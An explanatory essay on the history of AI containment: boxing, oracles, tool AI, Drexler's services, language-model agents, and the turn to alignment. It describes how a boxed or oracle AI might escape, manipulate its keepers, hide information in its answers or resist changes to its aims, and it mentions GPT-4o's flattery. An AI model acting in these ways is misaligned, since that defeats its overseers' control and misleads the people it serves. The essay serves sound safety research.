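5. To prevent this, the makers would have to stop information about themselves from getting in.
6. They cannot do so completely, because they designed the simulated world and its design reveals something about them.

He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. A simulation that nobody ever observed might hold, but nobody would learn anything from it, including whether its inhabitants were safe to release.

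The dilemma is real at the extremes, but a "leak" can be anything from the single bit in a yes-or-no answer to the thousands of bits in a page of text. An AI can lie with one bit, but it can't use it to plead, flatter or explain. Whether an AI could get itself released through what it shows people depends on how much they see and how well it knows them. The fourth step therefore requires a fairly wide channel or a well-informed AI. A designer can try to prevent both, but doing so makes the AI less useful.

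Chalmers thought perfect containment was an ideal worth approximating with early systems, which people could probably observe for a while without handing them control. He therefore recommended building AI in virtual worlds. He also noted that a simulated mind can't run faster than the underlying computer allows, and that simulating a whole physical world would take enormous computing power. A world with simple physics and separately running minds, much like today's video games, would need less. The inhabitants of such a world would have trouble reaching their own code to improve it. If they examined their bodies they would find no brains, and Chalmers expected them to conclude that mind and body are separate.

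If the inhabitants proved dangerous, he would leave them in isolation and perhaps slow their clock. He would not switch them off, because that would be a form of genocide if they were conscious. If they proved benign, their makers could remove the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication.

### The impossibility proof

Vinge and Chalmers argued that escape was likely. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that total containment is impossible in principle.

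They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a new program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is yes, the new program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When given its own text, the new program therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the procedure can't exist.

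The step from halting to harm is short.

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can take any program and any input and always report correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I, and ask whether T stops on I.
3. Write a new program N that runs T on I without affecting anything else and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
4. N harms people if and only if T stops on I.
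5. Harm's verdict on N therefore settles whether T stops on I.
6. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Containing it would then mean being ready for every possible program, and a container that stopped all the harmful programs and no others would need Harm. Alfonseca told Motherboard, a technology magazine, that reducing one problem to another in this way is a standard method in theoretical computer science.

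The mathematics in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is sound, but it rules out much less than the title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953 Rice showed that, for essentially any property of what programs do, no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program has it. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever print the word "hello", but programmers can still write particular programs that print "hello" and check that they do.

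The theorem rules out a procedure that judges every program correctly, but not one that judges some programs correctly and gives no verdict on the rest. Anyone can verify, for example, that a program which adds two numbers and stops will do nothing else. A cautious keeper could run only the programs that somebody has proved safe. The keeper would refuse some harmless programs, which the theorem makes unavoidable, but would never have to solve the halting problem. Strict compilers, which translate source code for a machine, already work this way and reject some code that would have run perfectly well. Engineers could still have as many verified programs as they liked, since they could combine verified parts in ways that preserve safety.

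People can also contain a program without predicting what it would do. Guards hold prisoners without knowing which of them would offend again, and a keeper who cuts the power after an hour doesn't need to know whether the program would have run forever. Real computers have finite memory, so whether a program on one of them will stop is computable, though computing it might take longer than the age of the universe.

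Refusing to run unverified programs would be a poor safeguard if no useful program could be verified. Today's AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can prove much about how they will behave. Nobody has yet defined harm precisely enough to use in a proof, either. These obstacles are serious, but they come from the current state of engineering and could shrink as it improves.

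In a later paper, Haider lists four obstacles besides incomputability, including Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the difficulty of verification, and concludes that containment is impossible. But Haider defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. People don't have that kind of control over aircraft or employees, yet they don't consider inspections and locks useless.

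### What the designs prevent, and what they cost

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy wanted to keep a superintelligence from persuading its keepers or hiding messages in its answers. He preferred questions that people could in principle answer without it, given ordinary software and enough time, and answers chosen from a short list. An answer with four options carries two bits, which leaves almost no room for persuasion or hidden messages. But the AI can then tell people only things they could have found out anyway, though it may save them years. It could also choose a wrong option on purpose, so keepers would have to check the answers that mattered.

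LessWrong's page on boxing lists periodic resets of the AI's memory among the measures that Yampolskiy and others had discussed. This resembles Lampson's 1973 rule that a confined program should keep nothing between calls. An AI without memory can't pursue a plan across several conversations or build on last week's research.

The encrypted box that Christiano proposed on LessWrong in 2010 is meant to secure the computer that the AI runs on. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them. The cryptographer Craig Gentry was the first to show how to do this for any calculation, in 2009. The computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the encrypted data are, so the AI can't send signals by changing how the machine behaves, and anyone who steals the running program gets only scrambled numbers. No one outside can read anything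 the AI computes until someone with the key decrypts the final output.

Christiano's box closes off Lampson's covert channels more thoroughly than any physical barrier, but it makes the AI run enormously slower. Even decades of improvement in hardware and cryptography might not make it practical for a large AI. The output also remains a problem, because somebody still has to decrypt and use it. The box makes most sense for tasks where a simple program can check the result, such as finding a mathematical proof, because nobody then has to trust the AI or even read its reasoning. No such program exists for checking advice on running a company.

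Babcock and colleagues put both schemes in their heavy category. They called such schemes a possible "gold standard" but wanted something that AI projects would actually adopt. The threat they had in mind was an experimental AI that turns out cleverer than expected. They imagined an AI whose only aim is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*, a game in which human players have already used bugs to skip levels. The AI would see bugs as part of its world, just as people see electricity as part of theirs. It would therefore exploit bugs in the game, and then perhaps in the machine that runs it, without needing to hate anyone or even want to be free.

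Besides blocking the internet, their container therefore has to let developers repeat a run exactly, so that they can study odd behaviour. It should restore the hardware to a clean state after each test and keep simultaneous experiments from communicating. It also needs tripwires, which are automatic checks that stop the AI if something looks wrong. The AI must not be able to remove them or inspect them in detail. Disconnecting the computer from all networks meets few of these requirements, and in 2016 no available software met them all.

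The proposed solution is defence in depth, which means layering ordinary security tools so that an AI that gets through one meets another. In an earlier draft, Babcock and colleagues wrote that no existing mechanism was enough alone but that layers could go "a considerable way" towards solving the problem in practice. If each of three layers failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. This calculation doesn't hold for an intelligent adversary, because the skill that gets it through one layer probably helps with the next. Layers still give developers more time, because an alarm at the first breach lets them shut the system down before it gets further.

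This is much less demanding than Christiano's encryption, and most of the tools existed already. But it offers no guarantee, and it leaves the developers to decide who may talk to the AI. Babcock and colleagues thought that the research of 2016 needed only light measures and that researchers would adopt nothing heavier, but that these measures would probably not be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. In 2017 the same three researchers published guidelines for building such containers for programs at every level of intelligence, and included persuasion of the staff among the threats.

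### Keeping an AI ignorant

Chalmers had wanted to stop information from getting in as well as out. In 2022 Jacob Cannell revived Chalmers's idea of virtual worlds in a LessWrong post, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. He expected powerful AI to resemble a brain, learning from experience in an environment. He proposed raising such AIs in simulated societies without computers, where they would have no reason to suspect that they lived in a simulation. Developers would observe how the AIs treated one another and keep the designs that produced benevolent ones.

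The AI's ignorance is supposed to make the test more reliable, because an AI that doesn't know about its testers can't behave well just to impress them. Babcock and colleagues expected an AI that knew of a test to want to pass it. Developers would have to simulate a rich enough world and then educate the AIs that passed, which would know nothing about modern medicine or software. Passing would also leave some doubt, since an AI that was kind to its neighbours in a village may act differently when it discovers that the village was a simulation and that it can think faster than everyone outside.

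*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* (2024) makes a stranger, partly playful proposal. Developers would translate a lot of scientific writing into Sumerian, a language dead for thousands of years, and train a capable "scientist" AI on nothing else, inside a secure container. A weaker AI, the reporter, would translate the scientist's output into English only when it concerned the permitted subject, such as drug design. The scientist would share no language with its keepers, and there is no online community of Sumerian speakers for it to influence.

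*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* appeals to least privilege, a rule of computer security that gives a program only the abilities its job requires. It adds that society can withstand some AI abilities better than others, and that developers can choose which ones an AI gets because they control its training. The authors had spent about two hours researching Sumerian and did not vouch for the exact scheme. They had some evidence that translation was feasible, because a small project had already trained a model to translate Sumerian into English with reasonable quality.

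Commenters on *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* raised several problems. One estimated that training a separate model for such uses might double the expense, and suggested Welsh as a cheaper language with most of the benefit. Another asked how far a company using the method would fall behind competitors who didn't, given how badly medical terms would translate. A third objected that an AI superhuman at physics and planning would be very dangerous even if it never understood a human language. The weaker AI acting as reporter might also pass on medical instructions that were on topic but served some other purpose, which puts it in much the same position as Vinge's masters.

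The commenter who proposed Welsh also thought that English might be safer after all. If an AI does most of its reasoning in written words, people can check that reasoning for signs of trouble, but translation would make it less clear. Keeping an AI ignorant so that it understands less about its keepers can therefore also make the AI harder for them to understand.

Language models are much harder to keep ignorant. Their makers train them on a large share of the public web, along with books and computer code, and that text describes how people think, what persuades them, how computers work and how they fail. It very probably includes the old mailing-list arguments about AI boxes. The humans in Yudkowsky's story needed millennia to learn what their keepers were like, whereas a language model learns about its keepers in training, before anyone asks it a question. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that a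 superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model human psychology even if nobody ever talked to it.

Developers can't fix this by deleting a few documents. Nearly all text is written by people for people, so even a chemistry paper reveals something about how its readers reason and whom they trust. A model that had never seen material about computers would also be useless for programming, one of the most valuable uses of language models. Chalmers and Cannell assumed in their designs that an AI could become intelligent in isolation and learn about humanity later, but a language model becomes capable by learning from what humanity has written, and it can recognise a test because it has read about tests. Removing particular dangerous subjects from the training text can still limit what a model can do in those subjects, but it doesn't keep the model ignorant of people.

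### Holding forever and holding for a while

If a box has a 1% chance of failing in any month, it has an 11% chance of failing within a year, 70% within ten years and 97% within thirty. It can therefore be true both that no box will hold forever and that this one will probably hold for a year. In practice, the monthly risk would rise as the AI became more capable and fall as engineers repaired the flaws they found.

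Much of the argument about boxes has failed to distinguish between these claims. LessWrong's reference page says that anyone is unlikely to be able to box an AI of human breadth in the long term, but that boxing may add some safety while people develop a friendly one. There is no contradiction in this, or in Chalmers's view that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape but that virtual worlds should be used for its predecessors.

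Chess players have long made games between unequal opponents interesting by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which is called giving odds. A boxed AI is in a similar position, since it may be cleverer than its keepers but starts with far fewer resources. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), titotal, the physicist who had disputed the falling apple, tried playing with odds against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. titotal is a moderate amateur who would expect to win an equal game about once in a million attempts. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without one rook, it won nearly all of them, and titotal's first win took about fifty attempts.

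titotal concluded that an intelligent enough opponent doesn't automatically win, and that at some level of disadvantage no intelligence is enough. The second point must be right for chess, since a lone king can never checkmate anyone. The result with the queen did not last. Stockfish plays as if its opponent were as strong as itself, and its developers had not prepared it for games that it starts a queen down. The developers of another engine, Leela, trained a version specifically to give odds, by playing against programs that imitate human mistakes. The author of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025), a LessWrong post with results from many online games, reports losing to it almost every time even when it starts without its queen. These are different amateurs, so the comparison is loose, but an engine trained for the task was clearly much better at overcoming the same handicap.

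A handicap that is ample against one chess engine can be useless against another, so whether it works depends on the opponent. Whether a box works likewise depends on the AI inside it. A box that has held an AI of roughly human ability is little evidence that it would hold a much more capable one. If the AI it held did not try to leave, that is also little evidence that the box would hold one that training has made good at getting around obstacles.

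Larger handicaps still worked. A commenter who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games kept losing to Leela when it started without its queen, but eventually beat it when it started without both bishops and both knights. With so few pieces left, Leela had only a handful of possible moves near the end, and the commenter could check each one for danger. Yampolskiy's short list of answers limits an AI in the same way. But a company that restricts its AI this heavily has less to sell, a drawback that handicapping a chess engine doesn't have.

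The analogy fails in other ways, as titotal acknowledged. The real world has secrets, new technology and people who change sides, all of which favour the more intelligent player. An amateur can also lose fifty games while learning how to win one, whereas the people containing a dangerous AI may not survive their first loss. If the AI hides its intentions, they may not know that it is working against them.

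The LeelaPieceOdds post calls odds chess a possible "tiny analogue" of keeping AIs in a box and making them solve alignment. Its author doubts that plan, but mostly agrees with its supporters about how likely AIs near human level are to escape. A commenter had only heard supporters describe boxing as a stopgap for AIs of roughly human ability. People who hold this view need the box to last only until the AIs have done something useful, and they disagree mainly about whether that work would make the next AI safe.

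A temporary box also requires someone to notice when its time is up. Chalmers suggested that the moment to decide might come when the systems begin to design others as intelligent as themselves. Babcock and colleagues were less sure that anyone would notice in time, because they thought the first human-level AI might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, in an experiment that nobody had thought to contain.

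## Oracles and tools: would an AI that only answers be safe?

Developers could build an AI that answers questions or suggests plans and leaves the acting to people. This would limit the AI's purpose, whereas a box limits what it can reach.

### Oracles, tools and boxed agents

Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle" for an AI built only to answer questions, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. A tool AI computes and displays options and leaves every action to a person, as a route planner does. Its advocates describe it as having no aim, whereas an oracle may have one, such as giving accurate answers, and its makers have to hope that the aim is harmless.

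A boxed agent pursues aims over many steps, but only inside its box, like a program that plays a video game on a sealed computer. A question-answering service on the open internet is the reverse, an oracle without a box. Designers can also box an oracle, which is the easiest kind of AI to box because it needs only a channel for questions and answers.

### What an oracle might still do

The case for oracles is that answering questions looks like a much smaller job than running the world. Designers would have to specify only what makes a good answer, not everything people value, and people could then decide what to do with each answer. A superintelligent oracle could still be very useful, for instance in working out how to build a safer AI.

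In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the available precautions and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Physical isolation does not stop an oracle from manipulating the people who read its answers. Its keepers could refuse to ask risky questions, but they can't always tell from a question whether the answer will be dangerous. They could also try to shape the oracle's goals. Utility indifference, for example, adjusts those goals so that the AI neither gains nor loses from some event, such as being switched off, and so has no reason to prevent it. But this requires designers to specify an AI's goals precisely, and oracles were appealing because they seemed to make that unnecessary.

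Even the aim of answering correctly can cause trouble. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous Gwern, lists several examples from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An oracle that tries to be accurate does better if people ask it easy questions, so it has a reason to steer them towards those. It has a similar reason to make the world easier to predict. If asked for next month's wheat price, it could study the harvest, or it could issue a forecast that leads traders to move the price to the predicted level.

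Bostrom noted that people can easily check answers to some problems, and can check a random sample of the rest with more effort. Checking one answer in ten would soon catch an oracle that cheated often, but it would miss a single sabotaged answer nine times out of ten. He also worried that an oracle that worked perfectly would give immense power to whoever controlled it.

### Two messages, or 2 to the power 10,000

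A message of *n* bits is one of 2 to the power *n* possible messages. A yes/no answer carries one bit, so it is one of two possible messages. A 1,000-word essay, at a round figure of 10 bits a word, carries 10,000 bits, so it is one of 2 to the power 10,000 possible messages, a number with 3,011 digits.

The extra room makes the essay useful, because an essay can describe a drug that nobody had thought of, while a yes/no answer can only confirm or reject an idea the questioner already had. But an oracle can use the same room to choose an essay for its effect on the reader. Suppose one in a billion of the essays that answer the question correctly would also persuade the reader to do something foolish. Picking one of these takes about 30 bits, because 2 to the power 30 is roughly a billion. That leaves 9,970 bits for the answer, and since the essay is still correct, checking it for errors won't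 reveal the manipulation.

Restricting an oracle to yes/no answers doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who wants an essay's worth of information still has to let that much out of the box. Ten thousand yes/no answers carry as many bits as the essay, although they are somewhat safer because the questioner decides what to ask.

These numbers measure how much opportunity an oracle has to manipulate people, not whether it would try. The proposal for tool AI was an attempt to ensure that it wouldn't.

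### Karnofsky's proposal

Readers of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In May 2012, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) why GiveWell did not recommend it. The institute hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals that were good for people. Karnofsky thought that releasing such an agent would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, however carefully its designers had worked, because they would be relying entirely on an untested theory. He also complained that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

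His counterexample was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. It has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D.
2. A tool displays A, its likely consequences and the other high-scoring options. An agent carries out A.

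Programmers could choose either ending in nearly all the software he knew of. A program with the first ending contains no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he called describing it as wanting something a "category error". He distinguished it from the oracle of *Thinking inside the box*, which he read as a trapped agent. With a tool, there would be no agent to trap, and people could look through its reasoning without fear of deliberate deception. They could also use the tool to work out what goals a later agent should have.

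Karnofsky had already heard the reply that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims, and suggested that the process of improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and deliver another tool. People had also told him that a tool would have to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and tell people what else to collect, and why.

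The third reply was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would not apply the institute's theory of safe goals either, so the world would need security against such people. His answer is a good reason not to fund the theory, but it does not defend tool AI, because it accepts that people may build agents even when tools are available.

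Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, saw a draft. He generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or mistakes that the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012, with contributions from Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman. He mainly criticized the second step, in which the tool displays its answer. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but a full explanation of the move is a tree of billions of positions. A more advanced tool might output a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

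After a few such answers, developers would ask for plans that people can understand. The program would then have to choose among possible explanations by predicting what a user would believe after reading each one. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports, with near certainty, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The tool causes this outcome without having any desires, because it searches for the words that produce the best score.

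Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the system is scored on. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can optimise advice without optimising it to win acceptance. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 to a client if carried out but has a 20% chance of being accepted, while plan B would be worth 60 and has a 90% chance. A system that maximises expected results recommends B, which scores 54 to A's 20. It could score 90 by making A sound attractive enough to have a 90% chance of acceptance. A system that scores each plan as if the client had already agreed to it recommends A and gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. Developers who train a system on its users' approval also restore its incentive to persuade.

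Yudkowsky also thought that the comparison with Google Maps hid how capable a useful tool would have to be. Researchers took about thirty years to establish that every position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer and to write a program that finds such solutions. A tool that out-planned humanity would have to be able to do research of that kind and write its own programs, whereas Google Maps only scores routes.

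He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. A computer reallocates its memory without a user's approval, and factory robots move without a human worker choosing each movement. People mostly notice the software that requests their input. He added that even if a tool were the right thing to build, its makers would need much the same specialists as the makers of an agent.

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to describe a tool version of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, using a vast collection of programs that nobody can interpret, so its users couldn't use it to find out what a plan would do to the world. Karnofsky replied that programmers regularly build readable displays for software whose workings don't resemble human thought. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize,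 a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and it would be hard to find out why it made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had found good ways to do so, and the two did not settle the point.

Karnofsky later moved towards Yudkowsky's side. In September 2016, he listed the risks of advanced AI in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), and he explained why at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, and now thought it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. It also seemed extremely hard to see how modern neural networks reached their answers. He still thought tools had some potential, but he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

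### Genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put oracles and tools into a division of four kinds of AI. In the case of city traffic, they would work like this:

- An oracle answers questions, such as which junctions cause the worst jams.
- A genie carries out a command, such as clearing this afternoon's jams, and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, such as keeping the city moving, and acts on it without further orders.
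- A tool has no goals and runs a calculation when somebody asks for one, as a route planner does.

The distinctions between them are less firm than the list suggests. If the city's engineers always follow an oracle's plans, the oracle is in effect a genie, much as Sotala's boxed AI was in effect running the company whose managers followed its advice.

Bostrom doubted that a powerful tool would stay harmless just because nobody had given it goals. To solve hard problems, software has to search a huge range of possibilities, and a good enough search will turn up solutions that its makers never imagined and wouldn't want. The software may also need to plan how it searches, and that planning could become dangerous before anyone sees an answer.

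*Tools want to become agents*, a short argument on LessWrong, describes how a tool AI could come to act as an agent without malfunctioning. Someone asks the tool for the best plan that uses the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anyone else, so the best plan may be to let the AI do it. A person can still refuse, but it would be hard to keep refusing advice that is honest and quite possibly correct.

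### Why agents might win

Gwern's essay, first published in 2016, gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools, one of which is economic. Suppose that software takes 50 seconds to prepare a decision and a person takes another 50 seconds to approve it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If better software needs only one second, removing the person makes the process 51 times as fast. The better the AI gets, the more speed its owners lose by keeping a person in the loop.

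That person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from mistakes by the human partners, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Karnofsky's own example has the same problem. People who use Google Maps want to arrive more than they want good advice about a route, and a self-driving car gets them there. Google Maps also does more than display information, because when enough drivers follow its directions, they change the traffic it is supposed to describe.

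The other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which examples to study, or how long to think about a problem, learns more from the same effort than one that has to use whatever people give it. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act where acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when to do nothing, and it covers performance, not safety.

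The economic argument is the stronger of the two. Many of Gwern's examples of useful "actions" are steps in training, such as picking the next batch of data or adjusting a setting. A system that makes such choices is technically an agent, but it needn't have any power over the outside world. Developers could therefore get most of the gain in learning and still sell a product that only gives advice. They couldn't get the economic gain that way, because it comes from removing the person who acts on the advice.

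### Drexler's services

Drexler, who in 1986 had suggested confining machines smarter than people, took a different view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which has a section titled "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed". He expected general intelligence to arrive as a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded job and then stops. In his example, a superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but its task would be to turn one text into another, and training for quality and efficiency would discourage it from spending effort on anything else.

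Some services would develop new services, so AI could still speed up its own progress. But the improvement would happen across a whole research industry, and no single system would need to rewrite itself. Developers would keep learning separate from use, as makers of self-driving cars do when they collect experience from many vehicles, train new software centrally and test it before release. Agents would still exist, as products with limited jobs. Drexler saw little reason to build a general agent with open-ended goals when services could do everything it did.

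This partly answers Gwern. Drexler accepted that the need for speed would push people to hand quick decisions to AI in markets and on battlefields. He thought the pressure would be much weaker for strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to judge the advice. Critics replied that an army whose commanders stop to consult will lose to one whose commanders don't. An agent that earns money with almost no supervision would also be very valuable to its owner, even if services could meet all the wider economy's needs. Drexler's own list of risks includes people building such money-maximisers, and services that together start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls the ideas important but still expresses scepticism about many of the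 conclusions.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it reasonable to restrict a powerful AI to answering questions. But he shared Bostrom's worry that an oracle with a fixed goal of accuracy would have reasons to seek more computing power and to influence its questioners. He thought developers would still need to get the AI's goals right.

### GPT-3 and the simulators

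All these arguments concerned machines that nobody had built. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write essays, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. It looked to many people like a tool, because it calculated which words were likely to come next, displayed some and stopped. It also looked like an oracle, because people could type a question and get an answer. It kept no memory between requests and could not act unless somebody used its text.

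GPT-3 acquired broad abilities by predicting text, without anyone giving it goals in the world. This is an important point in Karnofsky's favour. He had quoted Yudkowsky's older argument that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. But Karnofsky had also expected a tool to lay out its options and reasoning for inspection, and nobody could read the billions of numbers that made up GPT-3's calculations. Drexler was right that a system can learn a lot about the world without acting in it, but he had expected many specialised systems, and a single general model did many of their jobs.

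A language model was also a poor oracle, because it produced likely text whether or not the text was true. In September 2022 a LessWrong contributor called Janus offered an explanation in the post *Simulators*, which said that such a model continues a document as its writer might have. It imitates a student when given the start of a physics exam and a swindler when given the start of a swindler's letter. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it imitates simulacra, and argued that the characters can have goals even though the model has none, just as the laws of physics have no goals but govern people who do.

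On this reading, the answer to "Is it a tool or an agent?" can differ between the model and the character it is playing. This supports the critics of tool AI more than its advocates. Gwern had thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at imitating agents. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models could readily act out the worst kinds of agent. But the simulator reading fits a freshly trained model better than a commercial chatbot, because developers train chatbots further to play one helpful character consistently.

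That further training tested Yudkowsky's worry about explanations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and traced the problem partly to training on users' approval. Such training can lead a model to tell people what they want to hear even if it isn't an agent.

### From chat models to agents

A fairly short program can turn a language model into an agent. It gives the model a goal, asks for the next step, carries out that step, adds the result to the text and asks again. In March 2023, the same month OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, an independent developer released AutoGPT, which ran such a loop around OpenAI's models. In Karnofsky's terms, the loop replaces "display action A" with "carry out action A". He was right that the two endings are separable, but this also means a tool's safety depends on the people who can change its ending.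 Users had begun trying to do so within weeks of GPT-3's release.

The early loops often repeated the same steps without making progress. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with many steps, such as repairing software. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's screen and keyboard, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the change happened because agents make business sense and users want them. Gwern had predicted this in his economic argument. The evidence for his argument about learning is more mixed. Reinforcement learning made models much better at mathematics and programming, but they still got most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text.

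There is no agreed measure of how much of the AI in use in 2026 is agentic. Judged by capability, nearly all the leading models would count, since they work both as chatbots and as agents. Counting by use gives a different answer. In OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, about half of the messages asked for information or advice, which is how people would use an oracle. In a McKinsey survey published that November, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of an AI agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs was experimenting with one. The ChatGPT study supports Karnofsky and Drexler, who thought people would get great value from AI that only advises. The McKinsey survey supports Gwern, since so many companies were trying agents within three years of the first unreliable agent loops.

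Coding agents often fall between the two. Many ask for permission before running a command, which leaves the decision with a person, as Karnofsky wanted. But users can usually turn these requests off, and approving many harmless commands in a row gives them a reason to.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a 2024 post on the EA Forum, doubts that governments could avert the danger from agents by restricting them and leaving tools alone, because people will build agents anyway. Language models would by then be excellent planners, and the first capable agent could use all that ability at once. The post therefore considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planners, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. This policy would be reckless if agents were avoidable. It would also achieve little now, because developers have been turning each new generation of models into agents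 almost as soon as they have trained it.

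## How alignment displaced containment as the main aim

People had proposed boxes, oracles and tools partly because nobody knew how to give an AI the right aims. During the 2010s, most researchers who worried about superintelligence came to think that somebody would have to solve this problem, and that restraints could at best provide more time to solve it.

### Limiting what an AI can do, or choosing what it wants

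In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom started from a problem familiar to economists, that an employer can't be sure a worker will act in the employer's interests. A project to build superintelligence has this problem twice. Its sponsor has to worry about the developers, and background checks and audits help with that. The project then has to worry about the AI. Bostrom called the second the control problem and thought it would need new techniques.

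Bostrom sorted the techniques for controlling AI into two classes, which John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) summarises. Capability control includes boxing, tripwires, running the AI on slow hardware or with little information ("stunting"), and arranging incentives so that the AI benefits from cooperating. Motivation selection shapes the AI's aims. Developers could write these aims out directly, or give the AI modest aims that it can meet without affecting much. They could also tell it to work out what people would want after long reflection, or start from a mind whose aims are already acceptable and make it more intelligent.

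One of Bostrom's incentive schemes shows that the classes overlap. An AI's only aim is to collect secret numbers, which its makers hand out while it behaves. The first number is worth 99% of everything the AI could ever gain, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. If rebelling carries a 2% risk of losing the next number and all later ones, and cooperating carries a 1% risk, then cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, and rebelling at most 0.98. The AI therefore cooperates if it trusts its makers to deliver the numbers, though Bostrom noted that it might not. The scheme also requires an AI that wants only secret numbers, so its makers must already have succeeded in choosing its aims.

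Bostrom called capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", because unless people meant to keep a superintelligence contained forever, they would eventually have to rely on its aims. An unintelligent AI can't represent human values, and a superintelligent one may resist any change to its aims. Developers would therefore have to install the right aims at some stage in between, and capability control could hold the AI back while they did it. He also warned that a tripwire that shuts an AI down achieves nothing if impatient managers switch it back on.

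### The argument and its premises

The argument that moved the field had several authors. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. The further an AI's abilities exceed its keepers', the less likely any restraint is to hold.
2. An AI that needs restraining already has aims that conflict with its keepers', so they are relying on beating an opponent.
3. There will be little time in which AIs are capable enough to be useful but weak enough to restrain.
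4. So researchers should work on an AI's aims and not on its restraints.

The arguments about boxes from Vinge onwards make the first premise the best supported, but it describes a trend and doesn't identify the point at which restraint fails. *Option control*, a later essay on the EA Forum, reworks Bostrom's division. It points out that an AI's options depend on its surroundings as well as its abilities, so people may be able to limit the options of an AI whose abilities they can't limit. The essay describes it as worryingly plausible, but not obvious, that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent one. It recommends that researchers keep studying restraints even if they also need to shape the AI's motives.

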